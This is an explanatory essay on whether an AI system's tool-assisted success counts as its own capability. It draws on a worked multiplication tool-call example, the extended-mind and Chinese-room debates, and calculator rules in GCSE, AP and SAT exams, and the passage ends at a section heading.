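# Whether tool-assisted success should count as an AI system's capability

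## What the model, the tool and the harness each contribute

Large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do much of their work with the help of other software. A chatbot may run a program, search the web or query a database before it answers a question. People disagree about whether a right answer reached this way shows what the AI can do. Some say it does. Others credit the calculator or the search engine, and count only what the network does unaided as its own capability. The disagreement affects how people read test scores, compare models and judge whether a model is dangerous. Much of it depends on which part did which piece of the work, and a single multiplication can show all the parts.

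### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the product of 483,920,175,366 and 729,104,658,213. The answer has 24 digits: 352,828,454,062,602,452,180,958.

The *model* is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. A *tool* is a separate program or source that the model can call, in this case a Python interpreter. The *harness* (also called a "scaffold") is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The *system* is all three together.

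The harness sends the model the user's question and the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model can answer at once or request a tool call. Here it outputs text that names the Python tool and contains a one-line program, `print(483920175366 * 729104658213)`. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the call from the text, checks it and passes the program to the interpreter, which does the arithmetic. The harness then adds the 24-digit product to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which reads the product in its input and reports it to the user. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same division of labour. On longer tasks, this loop may repeat many times.

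The network recognised that the question called for a multiplication, chose a reliable method, copied 24 digits into a program and copied 24 digits out. The interpreter did all the arithmetic, with no information about what the number was for, and the harness carried text between the two.

Each step can go wrong. The model may skip the tool and answer directly, which is risky with numbers of this size. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems without tools. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that missed the true product by 1.1% on average, so a rough estimate would not expose them. The models could output only ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for written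 working. Larger commercial models do better, and often call a tool for large calculations. Writing out the working also helps, but every intermediate calculation still has to be right (*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). Long multiplication of two twelve-digit numbers takes 144 single-digit products. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 144 were right would be about 87%, and the model could still make mistakes adding them up.

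The same output from the same model can fail in one harness and pass in another, because harnesses differ in how they handle malformed tool calls. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher found that two newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields to their calls when editing files in a harness named Pi. In one user's session, this happened about 20% of the time with Opus 4.8. The edits in the bad calls that Ronacher inspected were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, silently drops unexpected fields.

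A tool can fail as well. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a weather service that is down. The harness returns the error message, marked as an error, and the model can then tell the user or try something else. A mistyped digit is worse because the interpreter will multiply the wrong numbers correctly and give no warning.

Finally, the model may miscopy the result or accept one that it should reject. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task when the model is given correct intermediate results, none, or false ones. An experimenter could test this step similarly by inserting a wrong product into the conversation and checking whether the model repeats it. The two numbers above end in 6 and 3, so their product must end in 8. A model that rejected a product ending in 5 would be adding a check that the interpreter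 does not perform.

### Capability and performance

*Performance* is what a model or system achieved in a particular test. *Capability* is what it would reliably achieve if given the task under stated conditions. The two can differ even without tools. In a small demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model multiplied three pairs of numbers and got one right. It gave 299 × 89 as 26,911, for instance, when the product is 26,611. The same model got all three right when its prompt included single-digit times tables and a worked example. Three problems are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how performance can change with the conditions while the network stays the same.

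Researchers use different thresholds for deciding that a model can do a task reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model when its chance of success exceeds zero by a set margin, which rules out lucky guesses. Even after 128 straight failures, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. A single average can also hide two different weaknesses. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up model that attempts each of ten tasks four times and has a pass rate of 60%. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, it has lost the ability to do some of the work. If it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, it can still do nearly all the work, but no task reliably.

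The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define capability for machine-learning models by adapting an old idea about people, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), that someone has the ability to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin give "trying" a meaning that an experimenter can test. A model tries to do a task when its output is best explained as directed at that task, which implies no will or intention. It has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which, across many instances of the task, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

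They also propose a behavioural test for the clause. The output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model told to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its output was not directed at addition. The test catches memorised answers in the same way. Under the definition, a refusal does not count against a capability, because a model that declines a task has not tried it.

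The answer depends heavily on what counts as part of the model and what counts as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the core mathematical function. They treat the prompt, the method of picking each next word and any software that runs code the model writes as background. They call this division largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a feature may count as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. They add that very elaborate scaffolding may amount to a new model. If nobody ever ran a model without its interpreter, the rule would favour counting the interpreter as part of the model.

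The definition does not settle whether the model can multiply twelve-digit numbers. The interpreter is a background condition, and with it in place the system may succeed nearly every time. The program changes when a digit in the question changes, but not when the question is reworded. The loop as a whole therefore passes the test, which implies that the model can multiply these numbers. But Harding and Sharadin also want to exclude rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. The last step of a tool call looks rather like that, because the model copies a product that is already in its input. The difference is that the product is there because of the model's own earlier output. A critic can accept this and still say that the model has shown a capability to write a program, while Python does the multiplication.

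### Narrow and wide ability

Philosophers of free will have two terms for this sort of dispute. Kadri Vihvelin, in a 2013 book, distinguished *narrow* ability, which depends only on what is in the agent, from *wide* ability, which also requires the means, the opportunity and nothing in the way. Franklin's review of the book, also titled *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, gives the example of an expert cyclist who breaks both legs, and so keeps the skill but loses the narrow ability to ride. A fit expert with no bicycle within hundreds of miles has the narrow ability but lacks the wide one. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, reports Vihvelin's view that two people who are exactly alike inside and live under the same laws of nature have exactly the same narrow abilities.

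Switching off an interpreter doesn't change the network, so the model keeps its narrow abilities, including the ability to write a correct program, but its wide abilities shrink. These terms apply to models only by analogy, because the encyclopedia reserves "ability" for agents and attributes only dispositions to other things. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents.

The cyclist case is easy because cycling by definition involves a bicycle. Multiplying doesn't by definition involve Python, so people can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about which act they are discussing. In everyday speech, people readily credit someone with an ability that depends on a tool. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes a conversation about a woman whose hands had become almost useless and who wrote by touching a wand to a specially sensitive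 keyboard. When her surprised doctor asked whether she was able to write, her husband said yes, and Kittle takes him to be crediting her with a standing ability.

Kittle also imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while music plays. One needs a particular song, one needs heavy metal, one needs classical music, and the fourth can use any music. All four have the ability even when no music is playing, but we can't describe each ability without naming the circumstances it requires. "Unaided" model scores also need this kind of description. A model tested without tools still has a prompt, a limit on its output and a rule for choosing each next word, and the worked steps in the demonstration above show how much such things can matter. Evaluators call the effort to find conditions that bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*. The extended mind thesis, the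 claim that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, would go further by counting some of those objects as part of the agent.

### Two differences that do not add up

A natural reply is to measure the contributions and divide the credit. Write S(M+T) for the success rate of the model and tool together, S(M) for the model alone and S(T) for the tool without the model, all on the same tasks. Then:

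- what the tool adds is S(M+T) − S(M);
- what the model adds is S(M+T) − S(T).

In an invented example, a model with Python gets 99% of twelve-digit multiplication questions right, and the model alone gets 10%. Python alone gets 0%, because it cannot run a question written in English. Adding Python to the model therefore raises the score by 89 points, and adding the model to Python raises it by 99. These gains add up to 188 points, so they cannot be shares of a 99-point score.

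Most of the successes need both the model and the tool, so both differences count them. In general, the two differences add up to S(M+T) plus an extra term, S(M+T) − S(M) − S(T), and they work as shares of the total only when that term is zero. In the invented case it is 89. Someone could therefore use the same three scores to claim that the tool did 90% of the work (89 of the 99 points) or that the model did all of it (99 of 99).

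The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, can split the score between the model and the tool. It averages what each part adds over the two orders in which the parts could join. This gives the model 54.5 points and the tool 44.5, which sum to 99. But weighting the two orders equally is a choice, and the split adds no information about how the system reached its answers.

The scores also depend on how the tester presents the task. If the question is already typed as a Python expression, the interpreter alone scores 100% and the model with the interpreter scores 99%, so the model's contribution is minus one point. The model and the tool are also not fully separate. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain published tool formats, and it says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. Replacing one of these tools with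 a custom equivalent could therefore lower S(M+T). The harness also affects the score, as the rejected edits in Pi show, so the three rates are comparable only if the tester keeps the harness fixed.

Someone who says that an AI "can multiply twelve-digit numbers" may be answering any of three questions. The first is what a person can achieve with the system, which S(M+T) measures regardless of which part does the arithmetic. The second is what explains the success. No success rate can show this alone, so one has to follow the steps and interfere with them, by changing a digit or planting a false result. The third is how much success would remain without the tool, which is 10% in the invented case.

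## Otto's notebook and the Chinese room

Philosophers debated how to divide this kind of credit long before chatbots could use calculators, and two thought experiments have shaped much of that debate. In one, a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook, and philosophers disagree about whether the notebook is part of his mind. In the other, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and they disagree about whether anything in the room understands the language.

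### The argument from Inga and Otto

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time needed to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect us to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same job and seems to differ only in being outside the head.

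From this, Clark and Chalmers draw what philosophers now call the parity principle: if part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. They add that credit for the result should also be shared between the brain and the object.

So far the argument covers only processes. To extend it to beliefs, they introduce two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument then runs as follows:

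1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Most of anyone's beliefs are stored in this way.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto as the stored memory plays for Inga.
4. Being inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
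5. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

An opponent can reject the second premise by saying that people don't use the word "belief" this way. Clark and Chalmers reply that they should, because otherwise every explanation of what Otto does needs an extra step about what he thinks his notebook contains. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains why he and Otto act differently.

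Most objections to the third premise point to some difference between a notebook and a memory. Someone could steal the notebook, but Inga could get drunk. Otto has to read his entry, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and Clark and Chalmers think we would still call them memories. They accept that not everything a person can look up is a belief, and they pick out four features of Otto's case:

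- **Constant use:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust:** he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
- **Earlier endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have endorsed something earlier for it to count as a belief, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They regard the other three conditions as crucial.

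### An interpreter, a search engine and a file of notes

These conditions were meant for people, but one can try them on AI systems with different harnesses. One harness gives the model a Python interpreter in every session, another gives it web search, and a third lets it save notes to a file and read them in later sessions.

| | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Earlier endorsement |
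|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Only if the model calls it whenever it is relevant | Yes | Usually | No |
| Web search | No | Mostly | Not if the model is careful | No |
| The model's own notes | Yes, if it reads them every session | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it wrote them itself |

The interpreter does not meet the earlier-endorsement condition because it stores nothing the model could have endorsed. The 24-digit product in the multiplication example did not exist anywhere in the system until Python computed it, so the model cannot have believed it beforehand. But the interpreter is more like the Tetris button than the notebook because it carries out a process, and we would certainly call long multiplication cognitive if it happened in someone's head. Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource that is always there when needed, such as a pocket calculator a person always carried, becomes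 part of that person's basic equipment. A model that has an interpreter in every session comes close to this, unlike one that gets an interpreter only for a particular test.

Web search does much worse on Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and they expected the internet to fail several of them for most people. A model answers many questions from its training without searching, and it never endorsed most of what it finds. Automatic trust is an awkward condition here, because a model that uses the web well compares sources and rejects bad ones, and so fails it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) see the same difficulty for people who use chatbots. They conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended", because people should check what it tells them.

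Without the condition of earlier endorsement, far too much would count as belief. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that anyone with a telephone could ring directory enquiries, easily and at any time, and would believe whatever number the operator gave. On the first three conditions, such a person already has true beliefs about every number in the directory, which Rupert calls absurd. Similarly, a model that accepts whatever its search engine returns would already believe a large part of the public web. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat", and Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, counts it among the main threats to arguments from parity.

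The file of notes comes closest to Otto's notebook. The model wrote the notes, reads them at the start of each session and usually acts on them. We have to read "consciously accepted" loosely, since nobody knows whether models are conscious. A user or another model may also have edited the file. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open.

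A stranger difficulty is that the same network may be serving thousands of other conversations at once, without these notes. Suppose the file records that a user's sister is called Anna. It would be odd to say that the network believes this, because it lacks this information in all its other conversations. It makes more sense to attribute the belief, if there is one, to the network and the file together. Clark and Chalmers reach a similar conclusion about Otto, whom they regard as a combination of a living body and outside resources. But Otto is still a particular man who wants to go to the museum even without his notebook, and it is less clear what is left of the AI without its file.

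### Who is Otto?

Anyone who says that a tool extends something has to say what it extends. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott separates the language model from the software product that people use, and either could play the role of Otto.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, worked through this problem with their own system, Digital Andy, named after Clark, who wrote the 1998 paper with Chalmers. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and cut them into passages. When a user asks a question, an app converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the passages with the most similar lists. It then sends those passages and the question to a GPT-3.5 model in one prompt. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation*.

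The model with retrieval resembles Otto because both rely on a written store outside the network that produces the response. When asked "Who is Otto?" with a standard prompt and no retrieval, the model explained that Otto is a name of Germanic origin. With retrieval, it described the man with the notebook.

But the model also answered correctly about Otto without retrieval when it was prompted to answer as Andy Clark. Its training data evidently included Clark's work. Otto, by contrast, presumably has no usable memory of the museum's address. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, and they don't think it is serious. If Inga chose to use a notebook, it would still help guide her to the museum, even though she could have remembered the way. The important question is whether the model uses the retrieved passages, and there is some evidence that it does. Only a version of the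 system that retrieved single paragraphs, rather than longer sections, could answer that Clark had a cat called Lolo.

They take what they call the agency problem more seriously. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy the app does the searching and the model only receives the results. Every run also begins and ends with the app, so one could just as well say that the model extends the app. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although a footnote says that this is the lead author's verdict and that the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters.

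Other systems may avoid the problem. In "active" retrieval, the model searches only when the probabilities it assigns to the words in its draft suggest a poor answer. Smart and colleagues think that this, along with newer models that call tools on their own, resolves both of their worries. The tool loop in the multiplication example works the same way, since the model calls the interpreter. But this approach solves only half of the agency problem, because the model determines when the tool is used while the harness still starts each run, executes the call and returns the answer. Anyone who thought that the app was the real centre of Digital Andy can say the same about the harness.

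Otto also wants to see an exhibition and has beliefs about how to get there. Whether a language model wants or believes anything is a separate dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) address it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by asking whether models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that several philosophical theories of representation support the view that models have such representations, but they find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. Smart and colleagues avoid the dispute by speaking of extended *computation* instead of extended minds. Their claim is much easier to accept but less interesting, since few people would deny that a computation can run partly in a network and partly in Python.

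### The Library Theorem

In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) tries to quantify what an external store adds. The proof treats everything a model can take in at one step as a single page, and counts the pages the model must read to find one item in a store of N pages. Without an index, the model can only open pages one after another, which takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average. With a tree-shaped index, in which every index page points to *b* others, each read cuts the remaining possibilities by a factor of *b*, so the search takes at most log_*b* N + 1 reads, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,000 pages and *b* = 10, that is 4 reads instead of about 500. If the model adds a page at every step of a long task and searches the store each time, the total number of reads over T steps grows as T² without an index and as T log T with one.

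Mainen then tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had to look up random four-letter strings by their numbers. With 500 entries spread over 50 pages, the model read a median of 21 pages when it had no index and one page when it had a table of contents. Shuffling the table of contents, so that it pointed to the wrong pages, cut accuracy from 94% to 58%. This is close to a laboratory version of Twin Otto, because changing the "notebook" changed the behaviour while the network stayed the same.

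Mainen takes the result to support Clark and Chalmers, arguing that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a model with a tool. The files do what a larger input window would do, so the parity principle applies. But Mainen adds the condition that the model must actually consult the store. In another test, the model had to use a two-level index to look up encyclopedia facts that were probably in its training data. With 200 entries, it got only 27% right. It used up its text allowance in 22 of 30 trials, and in most trials it never opened a page of entries. Mainen's explanation is that the model kept generating answers instead of looking them up because the content was familiar. If so, it failed to meet the condition of constant use. Familiar content can't fully explain the failure, however, because the same model scored 100% on the same number of encyclopedia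 entries when the index had a single level.

The theorem proves that an index saves a great deal of reading, but that doesn't make the index part of the reader. A card catalogue also helps a scholar find books far faster, and someone who thinks the catalogue is only a tool can accept every number in the paper.

### Part of the mind, or only connected to it?

Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that an object is part of the thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. A nerve connects to a muscle and makes it contract, but it isn't part of the muscle.

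The charge especially weakens one argument by Clark and Chalmers, who observe that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. A chess player's competence also drops without oxygen, but we don't consider oxygen part of the player's strategy. Similarly, a model's score may collapse when it loses Python, but we cannot tell from the drop whether Python was part of what did the thinking.

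Adams and Aizawa think that settling the matter requires a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no agreed account, and propose their own condition that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but a thought about a tree, they say, is about a tree without any such agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from convention, so the notebook on its own does no thinking. They also argue that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and DVD players, which is why a brain can recognise faces and a DVD player can't.

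Under this condition, it is hard to say where to draw the line in an AI system. The symbols in a Python program get their meaning from convention. Some people would say the same of everything in a network trained on human text, which would leave no thinking in the system for Python to extend. Others hold that a network's internal states represent things in their own right. They could draw the line between the network and the interpreter, as Adams and Aizawa draw it between the brain and the notebook.

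Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) with a parody of the pencil joke. Why did the neuron think that there was a spiral pattern in front of the monkey? Because it was coupled to the monkey. A single neuron doesn't think, but it is part of a system that does, so a pencil's inability to think doesn't show that it is never part of a thinking system. This answers the joke but gives no reason to count the pencil as part of the system. The parity principle was supposed to provide that reason, since it depends on what an object does and not merely on whether it is connected.

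Rupert attacks the principle itself and proposes *embedded* cognition instead. On this view, thinking depends heavily on outside props, often in surprising ways, but the thinker ends at the skin and uses the props as tools. Historians cannot understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if the embedded view explains everything the extended view does, we should prefer it because it changes less of what we already accept. Requiring that Otto endorsed the notebook's contents earlier strengthens the case for the embedded view, because endorsing happens inside the person. This gives the inside a special status and makes it natural to say that Otto *uses* his notebook.

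Rupert also argues that notebooks and memories behave too differently for one theory to cover both. In a standard experiment, people first learn that John is married to Sally, and then that everyone has divorced and John is now married to Mary. The old pairs slow down the learning of the new ones. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this trouble. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking them, and there is no reason to expect the same of a notebook. Rupert did not run the notebook versions, but it is hard to imagine them turning out differently. A psychologist who treated the two as one kind of thing would be unable to explain some of the best-established facts about memory.

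One response is that this is the wrong standard. Clark holds that Otto and Inga need to be alike only in how the information is available to guide action, not in the detailed workings behind it. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, goes further and suggests relying less on parity. On his "complementarity" principle, outside parts can belong to a thinking system even when they work quite differently from inside ones. Entries in a notebook stay separate and don't change by themselves, whereas memories in the brain blend and interfere with one another. A notebook is useful because it lacks these weaknesses, so we should expect the differences that Rupert lists.

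The model and its interpreter fit this description well, since each is good at what the other does badly. But complementarity loses the simplicity of the original parity argument, in which the notebook counts as part of the mind because it does what a memory does. If the outside part can do something completely different, a defender needs another reason to call it part of the mind and not just a very useful tool, so Rupert's alternative is still available.

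### The man in the room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) raises the problem of parts and wholes in another form. Searle imagines being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it specifies. These answers look to the people outside like a native speaker's, yet Searle understands none of them. He argues that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

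The *systems reply* to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of characters. On this view, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor.

Searle finds it hard to believe that merely adding pieces of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could create a system that does. His main answer, though, is to change the story so that the man memorises the rulebook and all the characters and does every step in his head. The man can now work outdoors, because the whole system is inside him, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, since there is nothing in it that isn't in the man.

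The systems reply is right that "the man does not understand" doesn't imply "the system does not understand". People understand English even though no single brain cell does. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that Searle's revised story makes a similar mistake in the other direction, because it assumes that if a man can't do something, nothing inside him can. A person's visual system may solve geometry problems that the person couldn't solve on paper. Perhaps the memorised program likewise understands Chinese while the man who runs it does not. Searle thought this absurd, and it does sound strange, but that doesn't prove it false. Defenders of the systems reply haven't proved it true either. They have shown only that the whole *could* understand when the part does not. To show that it *does*, they would need an account of what understanding is, much as Clark needs one of what makes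 a process cognitive.

Searle and the defenders of the extended mind also share the premise that location doesn't matter in itself. Clark and Chalmers start from the address in Inga's memory, which clearly counts as part of her mind, and argue that the equivalent entry in Otto's notebook must count as part of his. Searle starts from a man who uses a rulebook on a shelf and seems not to understand Chinese, and argues that memorizing the rulebook wouldn't change that.

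Searle assumes in his story that the room gives good answers, and nobody in the debate disputes this. The room therefore has the capability to answer questions in Chinese, and so does the man who has memorised the rules. The debate is about whether this capability amounts to understanding. A sceptic can accept every tool-assisted score as a fact about what a system can do and still deny that anything in the system understands the task.

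### Success because of ability

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, can assign credit without deciding where the mind ends. If an archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target, the archer deserves no credit for the hit. The archer was skilled and hit the target, but did not hit it *because of* that skill. Ernest Sosa and John Greco apply the same idea to belief. On their account, to know something is to reach the truth because of one's own cognitive ability.

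That looks too strict for cases where someone else is mostly responsible for the success. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor arrives at Chicago's railway station, asks the first adult passer-by for directions to a famous tower, and gets the right answer. The visitor now seems to know the way, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit.

Duncan Pritchard's *Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis* (2010) therefore proposes a weaker condition. The true belief must come from a reliable process that is properly integrated into the person's "cognitive character", meaning the settled abilities and habits by which they form beliefs. The person must also deserve significant credit for the success, though not necessarily most of it.

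Whether a tool is integrated into someone's cognitive character doesn't depend on whether it is inside his head. Keith Lehrer imagined a man called Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know that the device exists or why these beliefs come to him. The device is reliable, but it isn't integrated into his cognitive character, so Pritchard would not credit him with knowledge. Otto's notebook is outside his head but can still be integrated, provided that he keeps it carefully and has good reason to rely on it.

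Pritchard wrote about people, but one can look for something like integration in how a model uses a tool. A well-integrated model would call the interpreter for large numbers but not small ones, run the program again after an error, and reject an impossible product. A model that repeated whatever number came back would be more like Truetemp. Two models can also reach the same correct answer by using search differently. One might work out the answer from facts it found on several pages. If the other copies the answer from a page that states it, it has done about as much as the visitor in Chicago, who knew whom to ask but not how to get to the tower.

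## Calculators in school and examinations

School examiners have to decide whether to give credit for work done with a calculator, because every candidate must get a grade. They usually decide which skill an exam should measure before deciding what a calculator may do for the candidate. They call an exam *valid* if its scores reflect that skill and not something else. Whether a calculator makes an exam less valid therefore depends on the skill being measured.

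### Three exams, three rules

Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about sixteen. The national regulator, Ofqual, sets the rules for exam boards. Its *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2017) reserves between 33% and 50% of the marks for questions that candidates must answer without a calculator. The *Specification at a glance* (2014) from AQA, one of the boards, forbids calculators in the first of three papers. That paper carries 80 marks, a third of the total, and can cover any topic in the course.

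Ofqual's *Regulating Use of Calculators in New GCSEs, AS and A Levels* (2015) explains that if a calculator can carry out complex tasks, the exam starts to measure candidates' skill with the calculator instead of their mathematics. For a time Ofqual specified which functions a calculator could have in GCSE mathematics. It came to doubt that it could keep such a list up to date with technology, or justify restricting calculators in mathematics but not in physics. Ofqual's *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs, AS and A levels* (2016) dropped the list and left exam boards to either ban the functions that do too much or write questions that make good use of them. Under Ofqual's *GCSE (9 to 1) Qualification Level Conditions and Requirements* (2024), a board that allows calculators must publish its approach and keep the exam fit for purpose.

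The exam boards still ban some calculator functions. Under their joint rules, JCQ's *Instructions for Conducting Examinations (ICE)*, a calculator is "standard equipment" unless the question paper forbids it. It must not do symbolic algebra or calculus, give access to stored text or formulae, or communicate with other machines, but it may calculate the numerical value of an integral. JCQ makes this distinction because symbolic calculators show the algebraic stages of a solution, which examiners often want candidates to show themselves.

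The College Board, a US non-profit, runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test university-level courses taught in schools. Its *Clarifications and Exam Updates for 2026-27* describes the format of the May 2026 exam in AP Calculus AB. Candidates answered 30 multiple-choice questions without a calculator and 15 that required a graphing calculator. They then wrote full answers to two questions with the calculator and four without. The multiple-choice and written sections each counted for 50% of the score, so about two-thirds of the marks came from questions without a calculator, if the questions within each section had equal weight. The number of multiple-choice questions and the timing change in May 2027.

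The paper SAT also had a part without a calculator, but the digital SAT allows one on every mathematics question. College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) explains both decisions. The no-calculator part was meant to assure university teachers that high scorers were fluent in arithmetic with fractions and other rational numbers, and to address fears among parents and schoolteachers that students would come to depend on calculators. College Board now considers that rule out of step with how students use calculators in school and daily life, and with research on their benefits. A single rule is also easier to administer, and the testing software includes a graphing calculator so every student has one. Question writers check that a calculator does not make any question trivial, and include some questions on which it is little help.

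| Exam | Marks earned without a calculator | Symbolic algebra on the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics (AQA) | One third | Banned |
| AP Calculus AB (May 2026) | About two-thirds | Allowed |
| Digital SAT mathematics | None | Banned |

College Board also argues that calculators cannot undermine the validity of the digital SAT, because using them strategically is part of what the test measures. This is true, but anyone can make a tool-assisted score valid by including the tool in the definition of the skill. The score is then weaker evidence of the old skill, and a university teacher can no longer use the SAT to find out whether a student can add fractions by hand.

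The maths GCSE tests students with and without a calculator but gives one grade for both. A candidate who scored nothing on AQA's first paper, which doesn't allow calculators, could still earn up to two-thirds of the marks, and an employer who saw only the grade would not know about the zero.

### What the calculator leaves for the candidate to do

A question might ask for 3/8 + 5/12 as a single fraction. By hand, a pupil has to find a common denominator, rewrite the sum as 9/24 + 10/24, and get 19/24. An ordinary scientific calculator does all of this once the pupil types in the sum. These steps are the skill the question tests, so it belongs on a non-calculator paper.

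In another question, a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and pupils have to find the overall change. The answer is a fall of 4%, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A calculator will do that multiplication, but the pupil first has to see that the second 20% applies to a larger price. Pupils who think the two changes cancel out will get the question wrong even with a calculator, so the question tests almost the same skill whether or not calculators are allowed.

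Some questions fall in between, and the result depends on the calculator's functions. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which expression equals (2*x* − 3)(*x* + 4). A calculator with symbolic algebra expands the brackets and displays 2*x*² + 5*x* − 12. A numerical calculator can't, but a student could use it to set *x* to 1, get −5 from the original expression, and reject every option that gives a different number. This method requires some understanding of what it means for two expressions to be equal, but not the ability to expand brackets.

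College Board's rules for symbolic algebra differ between its exams. The *SAT Calculator Policy* bans it because it can interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT tests, and adds that AP exams do not have the same problem. Scoring probably explains some of the difference. SAT scores depend only on final answers, while much of the AP Calculus score depends on written working or on questions that do not allow a calculator.

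College Board's *AP Calculus* guidance divides the work in unusual detail. The calculator must be able to do four things: plot a graph, solve an equation numerically, and find the numerical value of a derivative or a definite integral. Candidates may rely on any of these, but they must write down what they asked the calculator to work out. For example, to find the area between the curves *y* = cos *x* and *y* = *x*², a student would write:

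- the curves cross where cos *x* = *x*², at *x* ≈ ±0.824;
- cos *x* is the larger between those points;
- so the area is the integral of cos *x* − *x*² from −0.824 to 0.824, which is about 1.095.

The calculator solves the equation and evaluates the integral, but the student decides which equation to solve and which function to integrate, and the marker can see both decisions on the page.

If an exam question asks for a relative minimum of *x*³ − 3*x*, the student may not simply use the calculator's minimum-finding function, even though it would give the right answer, −2 at *x* = 1. The examiners expect the student to find the derivative, 3*x*² − 3, and show that it changes from negative to positive at *x* = 1. They do not accept a calculator result as a justification. A right answer from a reliable tool can therefore fail to earn full marks, because the exam tests whether the student knows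 why the answer is right.

### Does practice with a calculator build skill or replace it?

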